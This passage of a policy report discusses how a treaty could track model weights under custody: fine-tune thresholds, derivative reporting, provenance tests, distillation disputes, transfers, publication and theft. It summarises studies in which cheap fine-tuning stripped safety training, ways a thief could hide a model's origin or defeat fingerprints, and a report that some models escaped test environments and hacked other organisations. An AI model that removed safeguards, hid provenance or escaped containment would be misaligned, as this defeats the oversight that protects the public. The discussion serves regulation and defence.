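None of these reaches the Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP. Generating the student's training text would take the example model another 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP, but the draft treaty has no rule on whether that counts.

### Compute as the test

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues applies its thresholds to fine-tuning too. Training the example model takes 4.2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so a fine-tune would need approval at 24 billion tokens and would exceed the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP at about 240 billion.

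A fine-tune on 50 million tokens, perhaps a hospital group's case notes, is at about 1/480 of the approval threshold. Sixteen H100s could finish it in about an hour, and a cluster that small need not be in a declared facility. Merging is even easier to overlook, because averaging two weight files does not optimise parameters by search or learning and so falls outside the draft's definition.

MIRI chose the thresholds to prevent superintelligence while leaving out most household and personal use, and ignoring small fine-tunes makes sense for that purpose. Such fine-tunes matter more when they start from an exempted model, because the most compute-intensive part of the training is already done.

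Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies another company's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The "indicative criterion" is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission's FAQ is firmer, stating that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of that compute.

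A third of the example run's compute is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, enough for 5 trillion tokens of further training. This is 210 times the Monitored Threshold and 21 times the draft treaty's limit on post-training, so a fine-tune large enough to trigger the European rule would be illegal under the draft without a carve-out. The Commission expects few modifications to meet the European criterion at present.

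Oddly, the fallback rule can lower the threshold for a modifier who does not know the original compute. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate that figure, the threshold becomes a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. The example model would normally not be classed as having systemic risk, so a modifier who did not know its compute would reach the threshold at 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, while one who had read the figure in a published final report could use 63 times as much before reaching it.

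The one-third rule also applies only to outsiders. The guidelines treat any later changes by the original provider as part of the same model's lifecycle. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, an earlier version would have treated a provider's own modification as a distinct model if it used more than 3 × 10^21 FLOP, about 7 billion tokens for the example model. The final approach suits the AI Act because the provider's duties continue anyway. But a custody declaration should include the developer's own derivatives, since each one is another file that someone could steal.

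### What a small fine-tune can change

Published experiments suggest that compute is a poor guide to how much a fine-tune matters. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported that they defeated the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples, costing less than $0.20. They also found that ordinary, harmless datasets could weaken the safeguards, so the hospital group might do so accidentally.

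*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) reported a similar result for a version of Meta's Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, the same size as the example model. The reported cost was under $200. The altered model refused only about 1% of harmful requests and kept its general abilities.

Those models are old, and some later safeguards are harder to remove. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) left dangerous biological texts out of the training data from the start. Their 6.9-billion-parameter models substantially resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of such text. This makes sense if safety training mainly teaches a model not to use knowledge it still has, while a model that never had the knowledge must learn it. But fine-tuning the example model on 300 million tokens would take only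 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP, so a threshold of 10^22 FLOP would miss such an attempt whether or not it worked.

Small fine-tunes can also raise a model's scores. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained an open model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 worked solutions. Its score on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 27% to 50%. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s and used at most 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP, about 1/400 of the Monitored Threshold. Much of the ability was probably in the model already, and the training taught it to reason at greater length.

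### Capability, purpose, or everything

A rule could instead require a report whenever a derivative can do something the original could not. That would cover the mathematics model, if someone tested it, but it could miss the removal of safeguards. The final report already contains scores for the version without safety training, so if a customer fine-tuned the safer version until it refused nothing, its scores might match those and show no new ability. The holder should therefore also report a derivative that refuses much less than the model it came from.

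Changes of purpose matter because the exemption depended on a purpose. Suppose the example run was exempted for medical technology. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes how drug-discovery software, when redirected to look for toxic molecules, proposed 40,000 that it scored as highly toxic in under six hours, including the nerve agent VX. This took hardly any compute, but a rule about purpose would have applied at once. Such a rule is easy to evade, though, because the holder states the purpose. Many fine-tunes also have no purpose beyond making the model more helpful.

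| Reporting test | When the example model's holder must report | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty's Monitored Threshold | Above 24 billion tokens | Nearly all fine-tunes, merges and small students |
| Commission's one third | Above 5 trillion tokens, outsiders only | Almost everything |
| New capability | When a test score passes a set level | Untested models and removed safeguards |
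| New purpose | When the use falls outside the permit | Vague or false purposes |
| Every derivative | Always | Only what the holder hides |

### Testing descent with the weights

If an investigator finds an undeclared model and can read its weights, the best evidence that it was derived from a declared model is usually its similarity to that model. The *modelDNA* tool gives a similarity score, but to interpret it, the investigator has to know how similar two unrelated models might be by chance.

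*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes a way to test whether two models were trained independently. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of units that compute intermediate results. The units can be put in any order without changing the model's output, as long as the connected weights move with them. Training starts from random weights, so two models trained separately would share an order only by chance, while a fine-tuned model keeps the order of its parent.

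The test works as follows:

1. The investigator compares unit 1 of the first model with unit 1 of the second, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on, and calculates how well they match overall.
2. The investigator shuffles the units of one model and calculates the match again, for example 999 times.
3. If the original order matches better than all 999 shuffles, the chance of this happening with independent models is one in 1,000.

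This probability is exact under the test's assumptions, whatever data either developer used. The researchers tried their tests on all 210 pairs of 21 open models and identified every related pair. The tests still worked after one model had been fine-tuned on many tokens.

Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can shuffle its units. The model would work exactly as before, but the simple test would find no match. The researchers built another test that first pairs up units by how they respond to the same inputs. Its output is not an exact probability, although it behaved like one in their experiments. The test still worked when they retrained individual layers from scratch.

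The second test can also find related parts inside different models. Meta started Llama 3.2-3B from a pruned copy of Llama 3.1-8B, and the test showed which parts of the larger model Meta had kept. It also found the layers that Mistral-7B and StripedHyena-7B share. It should therefore help identify pruned models and partial merges, which a comparison of whole files could easily miss.

These tests show that two models are related, but not which came first. Two fine-tunes of the same open model would also test as related. This is a small problem for the example run because it started from random weights. Any model related to it must descend from its final weights or one of its checkpoints, and the dated hashes in the final report show that the developer had those first. If an exempted run began from a published model, thousands of models unconnected to the run would descend from that same model.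 Investigators would then have to look for changes made during the exempted run itself.

### Testing descent from the answers alone

Often an investigator can only send prompts to a suspect model over the internet. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) designed a test for this situation in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*. They gave two models the same prompts, counted how often the outputs agreed, and checked whether that rate was clearly higher than with a group of unrelated models.

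The method was tested on more than 600 models with between 30 million and 4 billion parameters. Between 90% and 95% of the models it flagged were derivatives, and it found 80% to 90% of the derivatives in the test set. The example model is at least 17 times larger than any model tested, so the method's error rates could be different for it.

The results would also look worse in a broad search, where derivatives are rare. Suppose a test finds 85% of derivatives and wrongly flags 1% of unrelated models. If the Treaty body checked 10,000 models and 20 of them descended from the example model, the test would flag 17 of the 20 and about 100 unrelated models. Only about one flag in seven would be right, which is good enough for choosing which weights to request but not for accusing anyone.

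The developer can make the search easier by training the model to answer certain secret prompts, called *fingerprints*, in an unusual way. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) added 24,576 fingerprints to a model with 8 billion parameters without harming its performance, and the fingerprints survived ordinary fine-tuning. Having many is useful because each check reveals a prompt to whoever runs the suspect model, who can then block that prompt. The developer could file the prompts under seal with the final report.

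*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) examined ten recent fingerprinting schemes and found that a determined thief running a stolen model could get past all ten and still offer a useful service. Fingerprints are therefore more likely to expose a careless customer or reseller than a government.

### Students that share no weights

Every weight test normally classifies a student model as independent, which is correct. Output tests may detect some resemblance, but two models can also give similar outputs because they learned from the same public text.

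Investigators have a better chance if the teacher *watermarks* its text by slightly favouring certain word choices in a secret pattern. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, showed that a student can pick up traces of the pattern. When they could read the student's weights, they detected the watermark even if only 5% of the training text carried it. The chance of a result that strong without watermarked training was below one in 100,000. However, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) found ways to remove the inherited pattern, including rewriting the text before training, in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*

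The draft treaty does not mention distillation in its definitions or its rules on training. Training a student from scratch counts as a new training run, and the 8-billion-parameter student in the table would need no approval. Article VIII restricts research into training methods "specifically optimized to evade" the thresholds. That might cover inventing a new form of distillation for this purpose, but probably not using a standard one.

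American companies made distillation a diplomatic issue in 2026. On 12 February OpenAI wrote to a committee of the House of Representatives that Chinese companies were using third-party services to get around its access restrictions, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Later that month Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of training on more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It alleged that they had opened over 24,000 fraudulent accounts to do so, as Liu (2026) reported in *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?*

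Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* reports that Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said the prompts stood out because they were numerous, repetitive and focused on a few abilities. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

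In June, Anthropic wrote that operators linked to Alibaba had carried out the largest distillation campaign it knew of, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. On 8 September, several US agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies of distillation (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, 2026). At the end of September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

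China's Ministry of Commerce called the American allegations groundless. A spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese company SenseTime, told the same newspaper that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder". Alibaba had not replied to the newspaper's request for comment when the article appeared in June. In February, Liu noted that DeepSeek had not yet responded publicly to OpenAI.

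The ministry is right that distillation is common, and Anthropic agrees that it is often legitimate, but this does not settle whether the companies used false accounts. The evidence comes from Anthropic's own records, which can show who asked what but not what the companies did with the answers. Anthropic also used the case to argue for export controls it already supported. EconoTimes adds that the published figures do not measure how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI as a whole.

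A compute threshold would help little. If each of the 16 million exchanges had 1,000 tokens, they would total 16 billion tokens of training text. Training a 70-billion-parameter student on all of it would take 6.7 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below the Monitored Threshold. DeepSeek allegedly accounted for only a tiny share of the exchanges, but Muennighoff and colleagues needed only 1,000 solutions, taken from a Google model.

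Anthropic says it found the distillation campaigns by watching how customers used its service, not by testing the finished student models. A custody regime should also rely on monitoring use. The developer would keep records of unusually large or repetitive use, report suspected distillation promptly, as it would a suspected theft, and declare any student model that it trained itself or allowed a customer to train.

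### How far down the chain the duty runs

Suppose the hospital group fine-tunes the example model, a software company merges the result with another model, and a clinic makes a 4-bit copy of the merged model. If the reporting duty applied only to models made directly from the declared weights, a company could avoid it by making two changes instead of one. If it applied to every descendant and each model had ten derivatives, it would cover 1,110 derivatives after three generations.

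Each holder could report only the hash of the model it started from, and the Treaty body could assemble the family tree from these reports. The clinic would need to know that it had a declared model, but not about the original training run. Each holder should therefore have to pass on the model's declared status with the file.

The compute has to be added up along the chain. Otherwise a developer could fine-tune the model 12 times, using 9 × 10^21 FLOP each time. Each step would be below the Monitored Threshold, but the total of 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP would exceed the draft treaty's post-training limit. Under the Commission's guidelines, compute is already added up for merged models. Merging the example model's weights with those of a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP would take almost no compute, but the result would count as 1.13 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the systemic-risk threshold.

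The duty could end for derived models that share weights with the original once they pass the test suggested earlier for waiving declarations, which compares how well a model and free models do dangerous tasks. A heavily pruned model for reading X-rays might qualify quickly.

Distillation needs an earlier limit because people post the example model's answers online, other developers collect them along with the rest of the internet, and many models soon learn a little from them. The Commission leaves publicly accessible synthetic data out of its compute count because such data may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. A custody rule should likewise apply only to developers who deliberately collect the model's outputs for training. It could stop at the first student model unless that model itself reaches one of the dangerous capability levels.

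### Would the reports bury the regulator?

Critics could reasonably object that most derivatives are harmless. If the developer sells fine-tuning as a service to 5,000 customers and each makes one adapter a month, that is 60,000 derivatives a year. Spending ten minutes on each would occupy about six full-time officials for this one model, and most of the derivatives would be tools for tasks such as sorting invoices or summarising letters. Small customers might give up on useful projects to avoid the forms.

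The European Commission answers the same objection by setting a high threshold that excludes most fine-tuning. Even above the threshold, the modifier has to document only the changes and the new training data. The Treaty body could adopt this documentation rule without the threshold, so that a derivative's entry covers only what changed.

The customers in this example do not need to file anything, because they never receive the weights. The developer's servers train and store the adapters, and can automatically record the hashes of the parent model and the adapter, the amount of data and the stated purpose. At 500 bytes an entry, a year's log would be 30 megabytes. An automatic check with 500 test questions would show whether an adapter had weakened the safeguards. With answers of about 500 tokens, the check would use less than 0.2% of the compute of a 50-million-token fine-tune.

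The custody declaration would then give the total number of derivatives and describe individually only those that refuse requests much less often than their parent model, exceed a capability threshold, fall outside the permitted purpose or leave the developer's control. Inspectors could draw 300 entries at random from the log and test those adapters themselves. If 1% of the entries were wrong, the sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

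As with undeclared copies, a random draw cannot find a derivative that the holder left out of the log. Inspectors would have to wait until the model appeared somewhere and then test whether it came from the declared weights. The log also depends on few organisations holding the weights. Four organisations hold the example model's final weights, and the Treaty body can require each to keep records. If the developer published the weights, anyone could make derivatives without telling the developer or the Treaty body.

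## Transfers, publication and theft of the weights

The Treaty body can ask for declarations only from organisations that it knows have the weights. It therefore needs to learn about every new holder, whether the developer sold the weights, published them or lost them to a thief.

### What counts as a transfer

A transfer is any act that gives another party possession of the weights. A party possesses the weights when it has a copy, even an encrypted one, on equipment or premises it controls. Giving the key to a party that already has the encrypted file should also count as a transfer, because that party can then read the weights.

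| What the developer of the example run does | Does another party gain possession? |
|---|---|
| Sells the file to a drug company | Yes |
| Sells its legal rights but leaves the file where it is | No, only the owner changes |
| Sends a copy to its subsidiary abroad | Yes, if the subsidiary counts as another party |
| Puts a copy on a cloud company's servers | Yes |
| Sends a copy to laboratory F for testing | Yes |
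| Accepts a takeover by another company | No, the file stays with the same holder |
| Sells access through an interface | No |
| Publishes the weights | Yes, everyone who downloads them does |

A copy of the weights that crosses a border should count as a transfer even if it stays within one company, for example at a foreign subsidiary. A court or security service in the subsidiary's country could demand the file, and a different government would be responsible for inspections there.

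If the developer trains the model on rented servers, the cloud company holds the weights from the first checkpoint onward. The Treaty body can approve this transfer to the cloud company along with the training run. The developer becomes a second holder when it later downloads the finished weights to its own building.

The definition does not cover takeovers. If a foreign company buys the developer, the seven copies stay in the same six places, but the new owner can order the staff to send it another copy. The rules should treat a change in who controls a holder as a transfer. This would be fairly easy to enforce because takeovers usually take months and leave a public record.

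Customers who use the model through an interface get its answers but not its weights. They can train another model on those answers, but the rules on derivative models cover that.

### Reports, notices and approvals

The rules could require a developer to report a transfer afterwards, give notice beforehand, or get approval first. Suppose the example developer wants to send a copy of the weights to a new evaluator, laboratory G, whose server is badly protected. The transfer would take only minutes.

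If the developer has ten days to report the transfer, the file may sit on the weak server that long before the Treaty body learns of it. The Treaty body can then order laboratory G to delete the file, but it cannot be certain whether someone copied it in the meantime. A late report about chips is much more useful, because police can still seize them and send them back.

With 30 days' notice of a transfer, inspectors can visit laboratory G and ask it to fix the server. If the laboratory refuses, the developer can still send the file on the thirtieth day. The Treaty body can block the transfer only if the developer must seek its approval.

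A dishonest developer can ignore any of these duties, but an approval requirement makes it easier for employees to refuse to take part. If the law requires only a report within ten days, an employee who sends the file has done nothing wrong yet. If the law requires approval, the employee can ask to see it and refuse to send the file without it.

Requiring approval for each transfer causes delay, especially if the Treaty body has too few staff. The body could reduce the delay by inspecting regular recipients in advance and giving them standing approval, so that the developer would only have to report each copy on the day it sent it. The American select agent regulations, which cover dangerous pathogens, also combine approval with reporting. A laboratory needs government authorisation before it ships a listed pathogen, and the recipient must confirm receipt within two business days.

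### Rules for the most dangerous chemicals

The closest treaty precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention. It bans chemical weapons but lets states keep small amounts of the most dangerous substances, called Schedule 1 chemicals, for a few peaceful uses. The OPCW, which implements the convention, describes these in *Controlled Chemicals* as chemicals that have been or could easily be used as weapons and have very few, if any, peaceful uses.

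The rules for transfers are in Part VI of the convention's Verification Annex, which is available as the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*:

1. A state may transfer a Schedule 1 chemical only to another member state, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes.
2. The types and quantities must be strictly limited to what those purposes justify. A state may have no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total at any time, and may acquire no more than one tonne in a year.
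3. Both states must notify the organisation's Technical Secretariat at least 30 days before the transfer.
4. The receiving state may not pass the chemical on to a third state.
5. Within 90 days of the end of each year, each state must declare the year's transfers, with the quantity, recipient and purpose of each.

The Annex counts production, imports and withdrawals from old weapons stocks towards the annual limit. A state that made 600 kilograms in a year could therefore import at most 400 kilograms. The OPCW page describes the limit less strictly, as a ceiling on production.

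Saxitoxin, a nerve toxin found in some shellfish, has a small exemption. For transfers of five milligrams or less for medical or diagnostic purposes, the two states can notify the Secretariat as late as the time of transfer. The exemption removes only the 30-day wait, so states must still declare these transfers each year. States added it as paragraph 5bis after the original text was written, presumably because 30 days was too long to wait for routine medical supplies.

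The Annex requires notice of a transfer but does not give the Secretariat a veto. This makes more sense for chemicals than for weights, because a shipment of chemicals can be stopped on the way or seized on arrival.

| Rule for Schedule 1 chemicals | Would it work for weights? |
|---|---|
| Permitted purposes only | Partly, since the same file can serve any purpose |
| Member states only | Yes |
| Notice from both sides | Yes, if approval is also required |
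| No onward transfer | Partly, since a breach leaves no gap in the recipient's stock |
| Limits by weight | No, since one copy can become a thousand |
| Annual declaration | Yes, but a year is too long |
| Exemption for tiny amounts | Hardly, since every copy is the whole model |

If both the sender and the recipient report a transfer, officials can compare their notices. With nuclear material, if one state reports sending ten grams and the other reports receiving eight, the missing two have to be explained. With model weights, a comparison would expose a transfer that only one side had reported, for example if the developer said it had sent a copy to laboratory F and F's government had no record of it. It would not expose a copy made secretly on the way, because both sides would still truthfully report one file with the same hash.

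Physical goods need packaging, a carrier and customs clearance, and someone may ask for the paperwork at each stage. A developer can send weights electronically without involving anyone else, so a waiting period works only if the developer chooses to comply.

An adapter might be the closest equivalent to five milligrams of saxitoxin, since it does nothing without the original weights. The Treaty body could let the developer send an adapter to a laboratory without advance notice if the laboratory did not already have those weights.

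### The American attempt to control weights as exports

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a rule on exports of advanced chips and model weights. *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, describes the controls on weights as the first of their kind.

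The rule added unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations to the export control list, as item 4E091. A company would need a licence to send such weights to any country, and the bureau would normally refuse unless the destination was one of 18 allies and partners, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan. Companies with headquarters in those places could receive weights without a licence if they met certain security conditions. They could also store the weights in most other countries, but not in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, which include China.

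The bureau explained that a single diversion could give a terrorist group permanent access to everything a model can do. It also applied the rule to models trained abroad on chips subject to American export controls.

Some of the rule's details would be useful in a custody regime. Eligibility depended on where a company's ultimate parent had its headquarters, so a takeover could end a company's eligibility even if no file moved. The bureau also warned cloud companies about training a model for the American subsidiary of a foreign firm. The subsidiary might send the finished weights to its parent, and the cloud company could then be liable for helping to break the rule.

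The bureau exempted published weights from the rule, as well as closed models no more capable than the best published one. A published model stayed exempt after a company fine-tuned it, as long as the extra training stayed within a set limit. Access through an interface remained unrestricted. The example run was too small to need a licence.

Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the department announced that it was rescinding the rule and had told its officers not to enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The announcement did not discuss weights separately. Because the rule was never enforced,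 there is no record of whether licensing weights would have worked.

The department said it would publish a regulation formalising the rescission. The law firm Pillsbury later treated the rule as still legally in effect, after a ruling by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress. Pillsbury warned exporters that they still faced some legal risk, because the government has five years to bring a case.

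### Treating access as an export

In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, rather than possession of their weights. According to The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the order covered even foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The 2025 rule had exempted foreign employees of American and allied companies.

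Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* says that treating access to a model as an export is a new legal position. Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the weights of leading American models stay in the United States while people around the world use the models through cloud services. In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) asks whether the export is the weights, the act of running the model or the capability itself.

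Commerce eased the order for certain trusted partners on 26 June. Four days later it lifted the restrictions on both models, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

A custody regime should distinguish access from possession. If every new customer of the example model counted as a transfer, the Treaty body would receive thousands of notices about people who never had a copy of the weights. Access is also much easier to reverse, because a developer can close a customer's account in seconds.

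### Binding the recipient

The simplest way to impose duties on laboratory F is through a contract with the developer. F could promise to guard the file, use it only for testing, send it to no one and delete it afterwards. But a contract binds only the parties to it, and the Treaty body would normally have to rely on the developer to enforce it.

In January 2024 someone posted a 70-billion-parameter model online. The French developer Mistral confirmed that the model was a compressed copy of one of its older models, which an employee of an early customer had leaked. Mistral could take the matter up with the customer, but it had no signed agreement with the people who downloaded the file.

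A licence from the owner can set conditions for anyone who uses the file. In February 2023 Meta gave the first Llama models to approved researchers under a non-commercial licence, and within about a week someone had posted the weights on a public forum. Such licences usually rely on copyright, and it is unsettled whether copyright protects numbers produced by a training program.

A treaty binds states, which must then pass laws to bind the companies and laboratories in their territory. In the United States, Bureau of Industry and Security regulations apply the Chemical Weapons Convention's limits on Schedule 1 chemicals to private importers. An importer may buy only from a member state, for a permitted purpose and in a justified quantity, and must notify the bureau 45 days ahead. The bureau's *General Information and Overview of the Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* sets the same period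 for exporters. The convention requires governments to notify the Technical Secretariat 30 days before a transfer, so the extra 15 days give the American government time to send its own notice.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Who enforces it | If laboratory F passes the file on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The developer and F | The developer | The new holder has no duties under it |
| Owner's licence | Anyone who relies on it | The owner | The owner may have a copyright claim |
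| Government permit | F | F's government | F can lose the permit or face prosecution |
| Law against unapproved possession | Everyone in the country | The government | The new holder commits an offence too |

A law against unapproved possession is the strongest of these because it covers every later holder. The 2023 treaty draft by Miotti would have states prohibit possession of models above its compute limit. A possession law should apply only to people who know, or have good reason to suspect, what they have. Otherwise a clinic could commit a crime by downloading a merged model without knowing where it came from.

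Once laboratory F has the file, it should make its own custody declarations and admit inspectors. The developer should have to check F's security before sending the file, and should share the blame if it ignored obvious problems. If F is in a country outside the treaty, no government would have a treaty duty to enforce any of this. That is a good reason to copy the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule against transfers to non-members.

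### Publishing the weights

Publishing the weights transfers them to anyone who downloads them. Suppose the developer puts the example model online, 2,000 people download it on the first day, and the developer takes it down the next morning. Those people still have it, and the developer may not know who they are. The developer could keep declaring its seven copies, but the declaration would no longer serve a purpose.

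If the duty to file custody declarations ended with publication, a developer could escape it by publishing the weights. The permit should therefore state, before the training run, whether the developer may publish them.

The main argument for a ban is that publication can't be undone. People who have the weights can also remove the safeguards on some models for little money. A moratorium adds another reason, because the government would have let one developer train a model that nobody else may train. Publication would give that model to everyone, including people whose own applications the government had refused. They could then fine-tune it with too little compute to need approval.

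Advocates of open models argue that outsiders need the weights to check the developer's claims. Loke and Casper argued in The Wire China in June 2026 that researchers anywhere can inspect an open model without trusting the country it came from. Publishing the weights would remove several of the problems with custody declarations, since inspectors would not need access to a secure site or a way to confirm that they had received the right file.

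They also argue that open weights spread the benefits of AI and limit the power of a few companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave similar reasons in 2025 for leaving published weights out of its rule. It noted that small research groups use them to study safety, and that small companies have built some of the best translation software from them. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patient records to another company.

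In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, and advised the government to monitor the risks instead. NTIA's *Recommendations* assesses how much risk a published model adds to what people can already do. It uses the term "policymaking runway" for the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and open models matching it. Restrictions work best during that period, because an ability may be impossible to withdraw once an open model has it.

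A moratorium could make open models take much longer to match closed ones. Loke and Casper put the gap at a few months in 2026, so keeping a model closed delays the spread of its abilities only briefly. If almost nobody may train a model as large as the exempted one, open models would have to catch up through better methods alone, which could take years. A ban on publishing the weights would then give governments more time to prepare, but it would also leave the exempted developer without competitors for longer. For example, a hospital group with the only large medical model could charge other hospitals whatever it liked.

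The permit could deal with part of this problem by requiring the developer to sell access at a fair price and let independent researchers test the weights on site. These requirements could not fully replace publication, because researchers would still depend on the developer's cooperation and hospitals would still have to send their data elsewhere.

A reasonable rule would ban publication until the model passes the test suggested earlier for waiving declarations, which compares it with freely available models on dangerous tasks. The testers should fine-tune the model for those tasks before scoring it, since anyone who downloads the weights could do the same. A general model trained for safety research might never pass.

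### Open weights in Washington

American policy in 2026 has been moving away from testing models before publication. On 4 August, White House officials told leading American developers that the government's new testing framework would not cover Chinese open-weight models, according to unnamed people familiar with the matter cited in The Straits Times (*China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*).

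The decision was a setback for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wants mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and others in the industry say open models are good for AI's long-term development and security. Some officials had considered restricting open models, but the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said a regulatory regime would strangle growth and be obsolete within 48 hours.

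The immediate effect may be small. The framework is voluntary, and a Chinese developer had little reason to volunteer. Loke and Casper note that an American government centre already tests open models, including DeepSeek's, which it can do without the developers' consent. But a test after publication comes too late to keep a dangerous model from spreading.

It is also hard to stop people from obtaining a published model. China bans Hugging Face, yet Loke and Casper report that 41% of the models downloaded from the site come from Chinese companies. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control of published weights but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The permit is the obvious chokepoint for an exempted training run.

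### Theft and loss

Public evidence of weight theft in 2025 and 2026 is thin. Wiblin suspects that China is already stealing American weights, but this is not a documented case. Hoefer mentions a report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but the report relied on a single source, and Anthropic says the government never raised the issue. Even if the group did gain access to the model, that would not mean it had taken the weights.

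The Straits Times also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026 that some of their models had escaped secure test environments and hacked other organisations. It does not mention stolen weights, but the incidents suggest that a duty to report theft should cover any unauthorised copying, including by the model itself.

Existing laws and codes differ widely on how quickly to report:

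| Text | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US select agent regulations | Theft or loss of a listed pathogen or toxin | Immediately, with a full form within seven days |
| EU Code of Practice | A serious security breach, including stolen weights | Five days |
| California SB 53 | Theft of weights that results in death or injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |

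California's trigger comes too late for a custody regime, because someone could steal the weights and use them for years before anyone was hurt. The pathogen rules are a better model, and they also require a report even if the laboratory later recovers the missing material. That requirement matters even more for weights, because a thief can copy a stolen drive before the police find it.

The report should cover losses as well as thefts. If a backup tape disappears from vault D, the storage company may not know whether someone took it or put it on the wrong shelf. The report should also state whether the tape was encrypted and who had the key, because a lost tape is a much smaller problem if the key is safe.

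Large companies receive constant security alerts, and most turn out to be harmless. If the example developer reported every alert, officials would soon stop reading the reports. The developer could instead have 24 hours to investigate, then report if it still couldn't rule out that a copy of the weights had left its control. If it found clear evidence of theft sooner, it would report at once. It would follow up within seven days with a full account of which files were exposed, for how long, and whether their safeguards were in place.

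A quick report can sometimes stop a theft in progress. If a limit on outgoing data makes the full file take 31 hours to transfer, a thief stopped after three hours would have about a tenth of it. After a completed theft, the Treaty body could still warn the other holders, who may have the same weakness, and ask model-sharing sites to look for the file. If the model is good at finding software flaws, defenders could use the developer's copy to find and repair some of them before the thief finds them.

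A developer that expects a large fine for losing the weights has a reason not to report the loss. The law should therefore punish concealment much more severely than the loss itself, and reduce the penalty for a developer that reports promptly.
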